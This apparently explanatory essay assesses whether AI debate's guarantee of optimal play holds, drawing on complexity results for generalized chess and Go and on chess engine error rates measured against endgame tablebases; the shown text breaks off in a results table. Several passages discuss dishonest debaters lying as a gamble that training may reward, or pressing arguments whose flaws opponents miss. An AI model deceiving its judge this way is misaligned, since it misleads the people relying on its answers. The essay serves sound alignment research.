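# Do trained game players reach optimal play in hard positions, and what that means for AI debate

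## Debate and the assumption of optimal play

Debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot easily check. Two AI systems argue for their answers before a judge weaker than either of them, the judge picks a winner, and training rewards the winning side. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) introduced the method in *AI safety via debate*, with a mathematical guarantee that the correct answer wins if both debaters play optimally. Training does not guarantee optimal play. In chess, Go and some smaller games, researchers can compare the moves of strong programs with perfect ones to measure how far training falls short of optimal play, and in what kinds of position. Those measurements are indirect evidence of how well the guarantee would hold in practice.

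Human feedback can train an AI system on tasks that a person can demonstrate, or where the person can at least recognise a good result, such as a robot's backflip. But a person may read a long proof or a research plan and miss a flaw in it. A second AI system could point out the flaw, but its objection may also be wrong in a way the person cannot see, and so may any reply. In the debate method of Irving and colleagues, the two systems compete by exchanging objections and replies until the disagreement reaches something the person can judge.

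### The debate game

In its simplest form the game has five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides who won.
5. Each debater tries to maximise its own chance of winning. One side's gain is the other's loss, which makes the game zero-sum.

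After training, users can take the answer from step 2 and skip the argument. Both debaters are free to give the correct answer, so neither is assigned to defend a false one. If only one gives the correct answer, it is called the honest debater and its opponent the dishonest debater.

The 2018 paper's everyday example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice replies that a passport for Bali would not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after any one of these statements might have chosen the wrong answer. The exchange follows one line of argument through a very large tree of possible arguments, so it leaves out almost everything relevant, such as the beaches, the season and all the other destinations. A debater who switches answers halfway, for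 example to Hawaii, has conceded that the earlier answer was beaten.

Irving and colleagues use Go to explain how a single line of play can inform a judge about the whole game tree. A novice cannot tell whether a move by AlphaZero, a program far stronger than any human player, is good. But a second copy of AlphaZero can show the best countermove it finds, the first copy can answer that, and so on to the end of the game, when even the novice can count the score. The correct first move depends on the entire tree of continuations, while the finished game is one path through it. The result proves which side could have forced a win from the start only if both players are perfect. When they are merely strong, it is only evidence, because the loser may have thrown away a won position.

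Debate replaces the rules of Go with a human judge, so it also requires the assumption that lying is harder than exposing an opponent's lie. Irving and colleagues call this their central claim and treat it as an empirical matter that may hold in some settings and fail in others. If it holds, they hope that both debaters will tell the truth as convincingly as they can at equilibrium, where neither can do better by changing strategy.

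### Game value and value-changing errors

Consider games like chess, in which two players move in turn, chance plays no part, both see everything and play must end. Every position in such a game has a definite value. In the notation of *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), v(s) is +1 if the player to move in position s can force a win, −1 if the opponent can, and 0 if neither can, so that best play leads to a draw. The rules fix the value of finished positions. The others follow by working backwards:

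v(s) = the largest value of −v(s′), over all positions s′ that one move can reach.

The minus sign is there because the opponent moves next, and what is good for the opponent is bad for the player who has just moved. Optimal play means choosing, in every position, a move that attains this maximum.

A tree with two moves for White and two replies to each shows how this works.

| White's move | Black's reply | Result | Value for White after White's move |
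|---|---|---|---|
| a | c | White wins | draw |
| a | d | draw | draw |
| b | e | White wins | win |
| b | f | White wins | win |

If White plays b, White wins whatever Black does, so the starting position is a win for White. If White plays a, Black can draw by replying d, so b is the only optimal move. Playing a is a value-changing error because it turns a won position into a drawn one. If White plays a and Black replies c, each side has made a value-changing error. White still wins, which is the correct result, so neither error is visible in the final score.

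In *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play*, Haque, Husna and colleagues (2024) count mistakes this way when they test chess and Go programs. The standard is lenient about speed, because a player who takes fifty moves to reach a win available in five has made no error as long as every move keeps the win. No move in a lost position can be an error, and Haque and colleagues leave such positions out. In the rest of this section, a hard position is one in which strong players often make value-changing errors.

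The definition also implies that perfect players would get the same result every time they started from the same position. Haque and colleagues observe that when the leading programs play against themselves, Black wins some games and White wins others. So at least some of those games contain errors, even if nobody can identify the wrong moves.

### How programs learn to play

Working backwards from finished positions gives exact answers, but chess and Go have far too many positions to do this for a full game. AlphaZero and its successors estimate instead. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes a neural network with two outputs. The policy assigns a probability to each possible move, and the value estimates how the game will end. The part that produces the policy, which researchers often call the policy network, can play on its own by choosing the most probable move without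 searching ahead.

Search lets the program look ahead before choosing a move. The usual method, Monte Carlo tree search, follows many lines of play from the current position. It favors moves that the policy rates highly or that have turned out well so far, but still tries some neglected ones. At the end of each line, the network estimates the value of the new position, and the program uses that estimate to update its assessment of the earlier moves and choose the next line. This can reveal a strong reply to a promising move, or show that an unpromising move works well. Searching more lines usually leads to better moves. But this kind of search covers a small part of the tree and relies on estimates where it stops, so it proves nothing about the game value unless it reaches the end of the game in every line that matters.

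The program generates its training data by playing against itself. It trains its policy towards the moves that search preferred and uses the results of the games to correct its value estimates. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random settings and overtook the chess program Stockfish after four hours of training. Stockfish is also fallible, however, so overtaking it does not show that AlphaZero plays optimally. Self-play can also pass on mistakes. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) notes that errors in the policy and value estimates affect the search results from which the program learns.

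### Theorem 1

The 2018 guarantee replaces the human judge with an algorithm H that never makes a mistake and runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. The debaters may use any amount of computation. By Theorem 1, every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play in a debate of polynomially many steps gives the right answer. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with memory that grows polynomially with the question's length, however long it takes.

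The argument builds up one statement at a time. Without any debate, the judge can answer only the questions that H solves directly, which is the class P. If Alice may make a single statement x, the judge can say yes whenever

∃x H(q, x),

that is, whenever there exists some x that convinces H on question q. This is the class NP, of questions with a proof that is quick to check even if it is hard to find. Now let Bob reply with a statement y, trying to make the judge say no. Alice wins under optimal play exactly when

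∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

or, in words, when she has a statement that convinces the judge whatever Bob replies. Further rounds add further pairs of quantifiers, "there exists" for each of Alice's turns and "for every" for each of Bob's. The result is the definition of game value again in other notation: the formula is true if the opening position is a win for Alice and false if it is a win for Bob.

To finish the proof, Irving and colleagues cite a textbook result that every problem in PSPACE can be written as such an alternating formula, with polynomially many quantifiers. The idea behind that result can also be used as a debate. A computer with polynomial memory may run for 2^m steps, where m is polynomial in the size of the question. Alice claims that the run ends in "yes". She writes down what the memory holds at the halfway point, and Bob says which half of the run he disputes. Alice gives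 the midpoint of that half, Bob chooses again, and after m rounds they disagree about a single step, which the judge can check. If Alice's original claim is false, Bob can choose a false half in every round. If it is true, Alice can keep giving true midpoints and win whatever Bob chooses.

The idea of all-powerful provers convincing a polynomial-time verifier goes back to 1981 work on alternating Turing machines, according to Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Irving and colleagues first used it as a model for training AI systems in 2018, and they present it as an analogy. They do not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE, but they argue that a weak judge need not be the bottleneck.

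Only the honest debater has to play optimally. A winning strategy works against every opponent, so the honest debater can lose only by making a mistake, however well the dishonest one plays.

### Counting primes by debate

The 2018 paper illustrates the theorem with prime numbers. Checking whether one number is prime is easy, but counting all the primes up to a very large number is not. In the debate, Alice claims a total and divides it between the lower and upper halves of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too. Bob names a wrong half, Alice divides its count the same way, and they continue until one number is left.

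With x = 64 the true count is 18. Suppose Alice claims 19.

| Round | Alice's count for the lower half (true count) | Alice's count for the upper half (true count) | Bob disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–32: 11 (11) | 33–64: 8 (7) | 33–64 |
| 2 | 33–48: 4 (4) | 49–64: 4 (3) | 49–64 |
| 3 | 49–56: 2 (1) | 57–64: 2 (2) | 49–56 |
| 4 | 49–52: 1 (0) | 53–56: 1 (1) | 49–52 |
| 5 | 49–50: 0 (0) | 51–52: 1 (0) | 51–52 |
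| 6 | 51: 1 (0) | 52: 0 (0) | 51 |

Alice ends up claiming that 51 is prime. The judge finds that 51 is 3 times 17, so Bob wins. Over the whole debate, the judge has checked six additions and tested one number for primality.

Bob, however, had to be right six times. If he had disputed 57–64 in round 3, Alice's count of 2 for that range would have been true, so she could have told the truth from then on and won the debate with a false total. That choice would have been a value-changing error, and he could not have recovered from it against an opponent who counts correctly. An honest Alice runs the same risk if she miscounts a midpoint, because Bob can then trace the mistake down to a number the judge will check.

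Choosing correctly is also hard. For numbers of up to 200 bits, the debate lasts only 200 rounds, but Bob needs to know how many primes each range contains to choose well. The best known methods for computing π(x), the number of primes up to x, still take time that grows roughly as the square root of x, according to *A Note on Algorithms for Computing $p_n$* (2025). For 200-bit numbers, that is about 10^30 operations. The theorem assumes Bob can do this computation, however long it takes.

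### Optimal play and play that is merely good

Applying Theorem 1 to a trained debater requires knowing whether optimal play favours the truth, whether near-optimal play also does, and whether training gets anywhere near the optimum.

Theorem 1 proves that optimal play favours the truth when the judge is an algorithm that makes no errors. With a human judge, this depends on the central claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. The 2018 paper gives several reasons why that claim might fail, such as people's tendency to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. An early experiment with an image classifier as judge favoured the honest side, but it was very different from a debate in natural language.

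Irving and colleagues write that no practical system can play optimally, so "what matters is approximately optimal play." Whether such play favours the truth is uncertain. They hope that debaters near the optimum would sometimes overlook an argument without trying to mislead the judge, but they call this "far from a solid argument." The debaters' behaviour would also depend on the judge, particularly on whether the judge cares more about hearing a better argument or about seeing flaws exposed.

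In the prime-counting debate, Bob can choose correctly in five rounds out of six and still lose, so a player can make nearly all the optimal moves and still get results far from optimal. Players who are losing also have an incentive to gamble. A Go player who is behind will often start a large and risky fight, which lowers the expected score but raises the chance of winning. Irving and colleagues expect the same from a losing debater, and note that lying may be one way to gamble. This never works against a perfect opponent, but it sometimes works against one who can miss the refutation, and training will then reward it. They add that debaters need to be about equally strong, because a much stronger Alice might tell lies that Bob cannot refute.

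Some later protocols do give guarantees for debaters with limited computing power, but only if the question or its breakdown into parts meets certain conditions. Examples include the protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) and *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025).

*AI safety via debate* (2018) reports no known theory that explains why training by self-play should converge to optimal play. It describes a cycle that could prevent this, in which both debaters become honest and then, without practice, forget how to expose lies. One of them then starts lying again and wins for a while. OpenAI's 2018 announcement of the method, which has the same title, also offers no guarantee that debate will arrive at optimal play or correct statements, but points to the success of self-play in Go and other games.

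A more recent paper, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025), outlines what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. It separates the claim that training has reached an approximate equilibrium from the claim that, in any approximate equilibrium, the system answers wrongly in at most a small fraction of cases. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues regard an exact equilibrium as out of reach for training. Their evidence that training can reach an approximate one is, by their own account, weak. Equilibria are quick to compute in games small enough to write out as a table, but debate is not such a game.

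Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy for the correct answer may exist without any learner being able to find it. They model debaters who must learn how the judge decides from its verdicts alone, and they construct cases in which competing debaters can never learn the right answers, although cooperating ones would learn them after a fixed number of mistakes. They also think it unlikely that any AI system, however capable, will solve the worst cases of problems as hard as those in PSPACE. A system that seems to do so has probably learned which cases tend to arise.

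### Why board games serve as evidence

In a debate about a vacation or a research plan, nobody can compute the game value after each statement, so nobody can tell when an error has changed it. Go presents a similar difficulty. Irving and colleagues remark that an amateur can easily see who won a game but can hardly tell which moves were mistakes, even after seeing the whole game. Some board-game positions, however, have exact answers. Board games are also two-player and zero-sum, like debate, and researchers have trained very strong players on them, often by the self-play that the 2018 paper proposes for debate. Conversely, *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) treats any two-player zero-sum game as a debate about who wins it.

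The evidence mainly concerns whether training brings players close to optimal play. Chess results cannot show whether a human judge would reward the truth, because the rules of chess settle without error who has given checkmate. A program built for one game also differs from the language models that would do the debating, although exact answers can be used to test language models too. *GENSTRAT* (2026) tested ten language models against exact equilibrium play in 27 solved games. GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, chose an action that lost no value 99% of the time and did almost as well on the hardest games, where most other leading models fell to between 87% and 95%.

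But exact answers are scarce. In chess, computers have solved endgames with few pieces by working backwards from checkmate, and the results are stored in tablebases. In Go, exact answers are known for small boards and for endgames that split into independent parts. Haque and colleagues point out that no human or computer knows what perfect play is in the opening or middlegame of either game.

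## What complexity proofs say about optimal play in chess and Go

Chess has far too many positions for anyone to work out the game value of each, but a game that large can still be easy to play perfectly. In nim, two players take turns removing any number of tokens from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last token wins. The mathematician Aviezri Fraenkel points out that even a moderately sized game of nim has more possible moves than chess, yet a very easy winning strategy. *Computational Complexity of Games and Puzzles* (Costa, 2018) describes the strategy, which is to write the pile sizes in binary and leave the opponent piles in which every column has an even number of ones. With piles of 3 and 5, the winning move is to cut the 5 down to 3. Complexity theory can help tell whether chess and Go might have a similar shortcut that nobody has found yet.

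### Boards of every size

Complexity theory measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size, so it applies only to families of problems of different sizes. Ordinary chess is a single problem with a fixed 8 by 8 board. That board allows a finite number of positions, so in principle a program could play perfectly in constant time by looking up the best move for each position in a table. The table would need something like 10^44 entries, but that number is fixed, and constants don't count in complexity theory. Lichtenstein and Sipser (1980), in *GO Is Polynomial-Space Hard*, make the same point about Go on the standard 19 by 19 board.

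Researchers therefore extend the rules to boards of n by n squares for every n. They then ask whether a given player can force a win from a given position, and how the time needed to answer grows with n. The rules of Go work unchanged on larger boards, but for chess, researchers have to choose what the extra squares contain. According to Demaine and Hearn's survey *Playing Games with Algorithms*, the standard version keeps one king on each side, lets the numbers of pawns, bishops, rooks and queens grow with the board, and allows any arrangement of these pieces as a starting position.

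Besides P and PSPACE, the results involve EXPTIME, the class of problems that a computer can solve in exponential time, and EXPSPACE, the class of problems that it can solve with exponential memory. Each class contains the one before it, in the order P, PSPACE, EXPTIME, EXPSPACE. A problem is hard for a class if a computer can translate every problem in the class into it in polynomial time, so a fast program for the hard problem would give fast programs for every problem in the class. A hard problem is complete for the class if it also belongs to it.

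### The main results

Demaine and Hearn cover most of the results below. The result on Go endgames comes from Wolfe's *Go Endgames Are PSPACE-Hard* (2002), and the result on chess with a move limit appears in *A Note on the Computational Complexity of Selfmate and Reflexmate Chess Problems* (2022).

| Question, on an n by n board | Rules | Result | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can White force a win in chess? | No limit on the number of moves | EXPTIME-complete | Fraenkel and Lichtenstein, 1981 |
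| Can White force a win in chess within k moves? | k grows polynomially with n | PSPACE-complete | Storer, 1983 |
| Who wins a Go position? | Any ko rule | PSPACE-hard | Lichtenstein and Sipser, 1980 |
| Who wins a Go position? | Japanese ko rule | EXPTIME-complete | Robson, 1983 |
| Does a ladder, a running series of capture threats, end in a capture? | Go | PSPACE-complete | Crâşmaru and Tromp, 2000 |
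| Who wins a Go endgame? | Separate areas, each with a small game tree | PSPACE-hard | Wolfe, 2002 |

The two chess results differ because they assume different limits on the length of the game. If a game must end after polynomially many moves, a computer can search the whole tree while storing only one line of play at a time. That takes exponential time but only polynomial memory, which puts the game in PSPACE. Without a limit, a chess game can go on for exponentially many moves. Tournament chess has a limit because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. Since an n by n board allows only polynomially many captures and pawn moves, a fifty-move rule would keep generalized chess inside PSPACE. The EXPTIME result therefore applies to chess played on larger boards without the fifty-move rule.

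How long a Go game can last depends on the rule for kos. A ko is a local shape in which the players could capture and recapture a single stone forever. The Japanese rule forbids only immediate recapture, so players can still repeat a position by a longer route, and the game then has no result. *A Note on Computational Complexity of Kill-all Go* (Zhang, 2019) describes the game underlying Robson's proof, in which two players change the variables of a logical formula. White may change one variable to true on each turn and Black may change one to false, but neither may directly undo the opponent's last move. White wins if the formula is true when it is White's turn. On the board, each variable is stored in a ko, and its value depends on who has taken the ko. With m kos there are 2^m combinations of values, so the fight can last for a number of moves exponential in m.

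Superko rules forbid recreating any earlier position of the whole board, so the value of a position depends on how the game reached it. Robson's proof no longer works in either direction under these rules. Demaine and Hearn report only that Go with superko is PSPACE-hard and lies in EXPSPACE. Robson conjectured that it is EXPSPACE-complete. But Demaine and Hearn note that the problem stays in EXPTIME if all changes on the board occur in kos, as in Robson's construction, so a proof of the conjecture would need another kind of position. In 2019 Zhang still listed the question as open for kill-all Go, a variant in which Black tries to capture every white stone.

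The choice of ko rule also matters on small boards. *Solving Go under Positional Superko* (Kharma and Schintke, 2026) found that Black wins by 28 points on an empty 4 by 7 board under a basic ko rule, but by 12 under superko. An earlier solver took 3.3 seconds to solve the 4 by 4 board with basic ko and 1.1 hours with a form of superko. Computer Go commonly uses superko, for which the established lower bound is PSPACE-hardness, not the stronger EXPTIME result.

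Wolfe's theorem concerns the positions that look easiest. Late in a game, stones that can no longer be captured may divide the board into separate areas, each small enough to analyse completely. The hard part is choosing where to play next. Wolfe starts from a game in which two players alternately pick numbers and Left wins if the total exactly matches a target. In one of the paper's examples, the target is 14. Left picks 3 or 4, Right picks 2 or 7, Left picks 1 or 4, Right can pick only 0, and Left picks 1 or 5. Left's last two picks can add 2, 5, 6 or 9. If Left opens with 3, Right picks 7, and Left needs 4 more, which is impossible. If Left opens with 4, Left needs 8 more after Right picks 2, or 3 more after Right picks 7, and both are impossible. So Right wins. With long lists of large numbers, this kind of game is PSPACE-complete. Through several intermediate games, Wolfe converts the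 numbers into the sizes of plays in separate areas of a Go board.

### A formula as a game, and the game as a Go position

The proof by Lichtenstein and Sipser starts from quantified formulas, the same alternating formulas that express the value of a debate. A small one is

∃x ∀y (x or y) and (x or not y).

We can read the formula as a game between two players. The ∃-player sets x to true or false, trying to make the formula true, and then the ∀-player sets y, trying to make it false.

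| ∃-player's choice | ∀-player's choice | x or y | x or not y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x true | y true | true | true | ∃-player |
| x true | y false | true | true | ∃-player |
| x false | y true | true | false | ∀-player |
| x false | y false | false | true | ∀-player |

The ∃-player can force a win by setting x to true, so the formula is true. Setting x to false is a value-changing error, since the ∀-player then has a winning reply.

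The players can also settle the result without evaluating the whole formula. After both variables have values, the ∀-player picks one of the two bracketed clauses and claims it is false. The ∃-player then picks one part of that clause and claims it is true. If x is true, the ∃-player can pick x in either clause. If x is false and y is true, the ∀-player picks the second clause, where both x and "not y" are false.

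Lichtenstein and Sipser build a Go position in which the players must make these same choices. A player captures a connected group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. In their position, Black has almost surrounded an enormous white group. Black wins by capturing it, and White wins by connecting it to a group with two eyes. The group's only way out is a small gap that leads into a network of narrow corridors. Black plays the role of the ∃-player, and White plays the ∀-player.

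In a plain corridor, White has to keep extending and Black has to keep blocking. The choices come at junctions:

- **White chooses.** White can turn left or right. If White plays anywhere else, Black captures the group within two moves. If Black fails to block the turn, White captures three black stones and escapes.
- **Black chooses.** Zhang's version for kill-all Go works the same way. White has only one move that avoids immediate capture, and Black then decides which of two exits White must take.
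- **A test.** Each side of a variable's junction contains a point where Black places a stone if the play comes through. If the play later returns to that point from another corridor, Black can capture the white group if the stone is there. If it is not, White escapes.

For the example formula, the play first reaches a junction where Black chooses the "true" or "false" side for x. At the next junction, White chooses a side for y. White then picks the corridor for one of the two clauses, and Black picks the corridor for one of that clause's parts. That corridor leads back to a test point. If Black chose "true" for x and picks x, the black stone is already at the test point and White's group dies. If Black chose "false" for x, White can choose "true" for y and the corridor for the second clause. Both parts of that clause lead to test points the play never passed, so White's group escapes.

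Larger formulas need more junctions, and their corridors may have to cross, which Lichtenstein and Sipser handle with another device. The number of stones grows only polynomially with the size of the formula. A program that could quickly determine the winner of every Go position could therefore quickly decide every quantified formula, and so solve every problem in PSPACE quickly.

### What a fast program cannot do

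The chess result is stronger because some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which can be proved by contradiction. Suppose a polynomial-time program D could determine whether any given program, run on its own text of length n, answers "yes" within 2^n steps. A second program could then run D on whatever text it receives and give the opposite answer. When run on its own text, the second program finishes within 2^n steps, provided the text is long enough. It therefore answers "yes" exactly when D's answer is that it does not, so D cannot exist.

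Levin (2020), in *Fundamentals of Computing*, turns the question of whether a machine will stop in time into a game. One player claims that it will, by stating what one memory cell contains at the end. That player then states what three neighbouring cells contained one step earlier, and the opponent picks one of the three. They repeat this, going back one step each time, until they reach the start, where anyone can compare the claim with the input. If a claim about a cell is false, at least one of the three claims supporting it is also false, so the opponent can pick a false claim at every step back to the start.

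The debate in the proof of Theorem 1 is much shorter than Levin's game because each round halves the part of the computation in dispute, but halving works only when the computation's memory is small enough to write down. A computation that runs for exponential time may use exponentially large memory, so Levin's players have to go back through it one step at a time, which takes exponentially many rounds. Debates of polynomial length therefore reach PSPACE, while games with no limit on length can reach EXPTIME.

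Since generalized chess is EXPTIME-complete, no polynomial-time program can determine the winner of every position. Fraenkel, who co-wrote the chess proof, calls this "a provable intractability" in *Combinatorial Games* (2002). For games known only to be PSPACE-hard, the same conclusion follows only if P and PSPACE are different, which nearly all complexity theorists expect but no one has proved.

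Naming the winner is a different task from playing well, but in a game of polynomial length the difference hardly matters. A fast program that chose perfect moves could play both sides to the end, and the result would be the game value. In chess without a move limit, playing to the end could take exponentially long, but it would need only enough memory for the current position and a move counter. A fast program that won every won position would therefore place all of EXPTIME inside PSPACE, which is widely disbelieved but has not been ruled out. So for generalized chess, fast perfect judgement is provably impossible, while fast perfect play is known to be impossible only if we assume that EXPTIME is not contained in PSPACE. Levin shows how to remove the difference by changing a game's rules so that, before play begins, one player proposes starting positions and the other chooses which side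 to take. Nobody can choose sides perfectly without knowing who wins.

### Trained networks as circuits

The time hierarchy theorem is about a single program that handles boards of every size. A trained network is more like a fixed circuit, because it takes a board of one size and performs the same number of operations on every position. To apply complexity theory to networks, we have to imagine a separate network for each board size n and ask whether the networks can play optimally while their size grows only polynomially in n. P/poly is the class of problems that circuits of polynomial size can solve. Its definition doesn't limit how long it takes to find the circuits, so each network could contain the results of exponentially long training. The time hierarchy theorem therefore does not rule out optimal play by networks of polynomial size.

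Whether all of EXPTIME lies in P/poly is a long-standing open problem. A theorem by Albert Meyer, which Richard Karp and Richard Lipton published in 1980, gives a reason to doubt it. If polynomial-size circuits were enough for every problem in EXPTIME, then every such problem could be written in the form

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y),

which is a debate with just two statements.

Generalized chess shows why. Suppose Alice claims that White can force checkmate from position q. If small circuits can solve every problem in EXPTIME, then some small circuit gives, for each position, the number of moves White needs to force checkmate, or reports that White cannot. Alice's only statement describes this circuit, and Bob's only statement names a position where its answers are inconsistent. For example, the circuit may give ten moves for a position where White is to move, though no legal move leads to a position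 with nine or fewer. On Black's turn, every legal move must lead to a smaller number. The judge runs the circuit on Bob's position and on those one move away, of which there are only polynomially many. If Alice's claim is true and the circuit is correct, no inconsistent position exists. If the claim is false, the numbers cannot keep falling all the way to a real checkmate, so Bob can name a position where they are inconsistent.

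Few complexity theorists believe that two statements can replace exponentially long games, but no one has proved that they can't. If they could, P would differ from NP, because if P equaled NP, all questions of the two-statement form would be in P, and so would EXPTIME, which is known to be false. The case against perfect networks of polynomial size is therefore strong but depends on an unproven assumption. The same argument applies to PSPACE. If such networks could play every game of polynomial length perfectly, a judge could decide no more questions with longer debates than with two-statement debates.

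Adding search does not avoid the problem, since a network that examines polynomially many positions before moving amounts to a larger circuit of polynomial size. The conclusion is firmer if training is limited too. If a single procedure trains a network for any board size from a fixed random seed and then uses it to judge a position, all in polynomial time, the whole procedure is an ordinary program and the hierarchy theorem applies without further assumptions. The networks it produces must therefore misjudge some chess positions on infinitely many board sizes.

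### Worst cases and typical positions

These theorems don't rule out perfect play on a real board. They describe how difficulty grows with board size n, so a game could be easy up to n = 19 and become hard only on larger boards. Generalized checkers without a limit on moves is EXPTIME-complete, yet Demaine and Hearn report that Schaeffer and colleagues computed that the ordinary starting position is a draw.

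The theorems also concern the worst case. A program could judge nearly every position correctly without contradicting them, as long as it failed on some. Many chess positions are easy, such as those with a checkmate in one move. The positions in the proofs are artificial, and no ordinary game of Go produces a giant group fleeing through a maze of corridors. Lichtenstein and Sipser acknowledge that their result has no direct bearing on play from an empty board. In Hex, where players try to connect opposite sides of a board, deciding who wins an arbitrary position is PSPACE-complete, but a short argument by John Nash proves that the first player has a winning strategy from the empty board. The argument does not provide that strategy, and Demaine and Hearn know of no efficient description of one.

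Wolfe's endgames are closer to normal play, because real games also break up into separate areas. But the proof needs many areas with carefully chosen values, so it does not show how often a strong program would make mistakes in real endgames.

Some problems are hard on more than a few inputs. Levin presents a 1959 theorem by Michael Rabin that yields problems for which every fast method fails on all but finitely many inputs. Other problems, called random self-reducible, are about as hard on random inputs as on the worst ones. PSPACE has complete problems of this kind, and Luca Trevisan and Salil Vadhan published a construction of one in 2007.

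The method behind such problems is to replace logic with arithmetic. "x and y" becomes the product xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and the variables may take values other than 0 and 1. A formula then turns into a polynomial over a finite set of numbers, with extra steps to keep its degree low. Suppose somebody needs the value of a polynomial of degree 100 at one particularly difficult point:

1. Draw a line through the point in a random direction.
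2. Ask a program for the polynomial's value at 101 other points on the line. Each of them, taken alone, is a completely random input.
3. Since 101 values determine a polynomial of degree 100 along a line, calculate the value at the difficult point from them.

If the program is wrong on one in a thousand random inputs, all 101 answers are correct at least 89% of the time, and repeating the procedure makes a wrong result very unlikely. A program that is nearly always right on random inputs could therefore be used to solve the hardest inputs too. No fast program is that reliable unless every problem in PSPACE has a fast randomized solution.

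Because Go is PSPACE-hard, each random input translates into a Go position with the same answer. Under the same assumption, this gives a practical way to generate n by n positions, a noticeable share of which any fast program would misjudge. But these positions are still mazes of corridors, and the result gives no error rate for positions that arise when two strong programs play each other, or for the board sizes people use.

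### Efficient debaters

Theorem 1 covers so many questions because a debate is a game of polynomial length. Irving and colleagues list perfect play in Go with a turn limit among the problems debate can solve. Optimal play in debate is therefore at least as hard as optimal play in such games. If polynomial-time debaters could play every such debate optimally, running the debate and applying the judge would give the correct answer in polynomial time, so P would equal PSPACE.

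Requiring optimal play only from the honest debater does not avoid this difficulty. Which side is honest depends on the question, so honest debaters would need a fast strategy that wins for "yes" whenever the answer is yes, and another that wins for "no" whenever the answer is no. Playing the two strategies against each other would again solve the problem quickly. If P and PSPACE differ, as is generally assumed, efficient debaters must therefore lose some debates in which they defend the true answer and could have won.

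Reducing the judge's work does not remove this limit. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves that whenever debate can decide a problem, the judge needs to consult the transcript only a logarithmic number of times. For a question a million bits long, that is a small multiple of 20. But the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and their work can still be exponential.

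The worst case may matter more in debate than in board games. A chess player cannot turn an ordinary opening into a position from a hardness proof, but a debater has much more freedom over what to say. A dishonest debater benefits from any argument whose flaw the opponent cannot find, even one whose flaw the dishonest debater could not find either. But an honest debater can sometimes choose a simpler argument for the same answer, and developers can avoid questions that the debaters cannot solve. How often trained debaters would face positions beyond their ability depends on the questions they receive and on what their opponents learn to do.

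## Chess engines checked against endgame tablebases

When only a few pieces are left on an ordinary chessboard, researchers can measure a program's error rate, which the hardness proofs do not provide. They give the program a position, let it choose a move, and check in a tablebase whether the move changed the position's value.

### How tablebases work

A tablebase covers every arrangement of a given set of pieces, such as king and rook against king. The program that builds it first finds every checkmate and marks it as lost for the side to move. It then works backwards, repeating two steps:

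1. Mark a position as won if some legal move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.
2. Mark a position as lost if every legal move leads to a position that is won for the opponent.

When a round marks no new positions, every position still unmarked is a draw. The round in which a position is marked also gives its distance to checkmate.

Captures and promotions change the set of pieces, so the program needs the tables for the resulting endings first. Lichess' *Op1* (2026), a free chess site's announcement of new tables, gives the example of king, rook and three pawns against king, rook and pawn. The possible promotions lead to 175 eight-piece endings. Allowing promotion only to a queen would reduce that to eight but would make some entries wrong.

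Each entry holds the game value and usually a distance. Some tables count the half-moves (single turns by one player) to checkmate. Others count the half-moves to the next winning capture or pawn move, which shows whether the fifty-move rule would turn a win into a draw.

Complete tables exist for up to seven pieces, counting the kings. Volunteers finished the first free seven-piece set in 2018. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* gives its size as 423,836,835,667,331 positions in 18.4 terabytes, or about a third of a bit per position. In one of those positions, the losing side can hold out for 1,034 half-moves before the winner makes a decisive capture.

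Eight-piece tables are only partly done. In February 2026 Lichess released tables for positions in which at least one white pawn and one black pawn face each other on the same file. They cover about 1.3% of the 3.8 × 10^16 legal eight-piece positions, but roughly half of the eight-piece endings reached in real games. One such ending comes from the 1984 world championship match between Karpov and Kasparov, where analysts took about thirty years to establish that only one move drew. Lichess describes full eight-piece tables as "not on the horizon." Ronald de Man, who wrote the program behind the seven-piece set, agrees in the forum thread *Tablebase suggestion* (Ajedrecista and others, 2026). He now has a generator that could build eight-piece tables on a computer with 128 gigabytes of memory, but it would be very slow, and the tables would be too big to handle.

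### Leela Chess Zero with three and four pieces

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that volunteers built to reproduce AlphaZero. It learns and searches in the same way, and by 2020 it had passed AlphaZero's published strength. In *On the Road to Perfection?*, Haque, Wei and Müller (2022) tested version 0.27 on nine endings, using every position that was won or drawn for the side to move and in which at least one move would worsen the result. Three of the endings were a king and a queen, rook or pawn against a bare king. The other six were all the endings with two pieces on each side, counting kings, in which either side has a real chance of winning.

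The tests used two networks from the same training run. The weak one came 60 updates after random play and was rated 1717 on the project's self-play scale. The strong one, rated 3062, was the run's best as of May 2021. Each network first chose moves from its policy alone and then with searches of different sizes. The table gives the number of value-changing errors. The counts for larger searches come from Haque's 2021 master's thesis, also called *On the Road to Perfection?*. Each side also has a king.

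| Ending | Positions | Weak, no search | Weak, 1,600 simulations | Strong, no search | Strong, 400 simulations | Strong, 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn against nothing | 8,596 | 390 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
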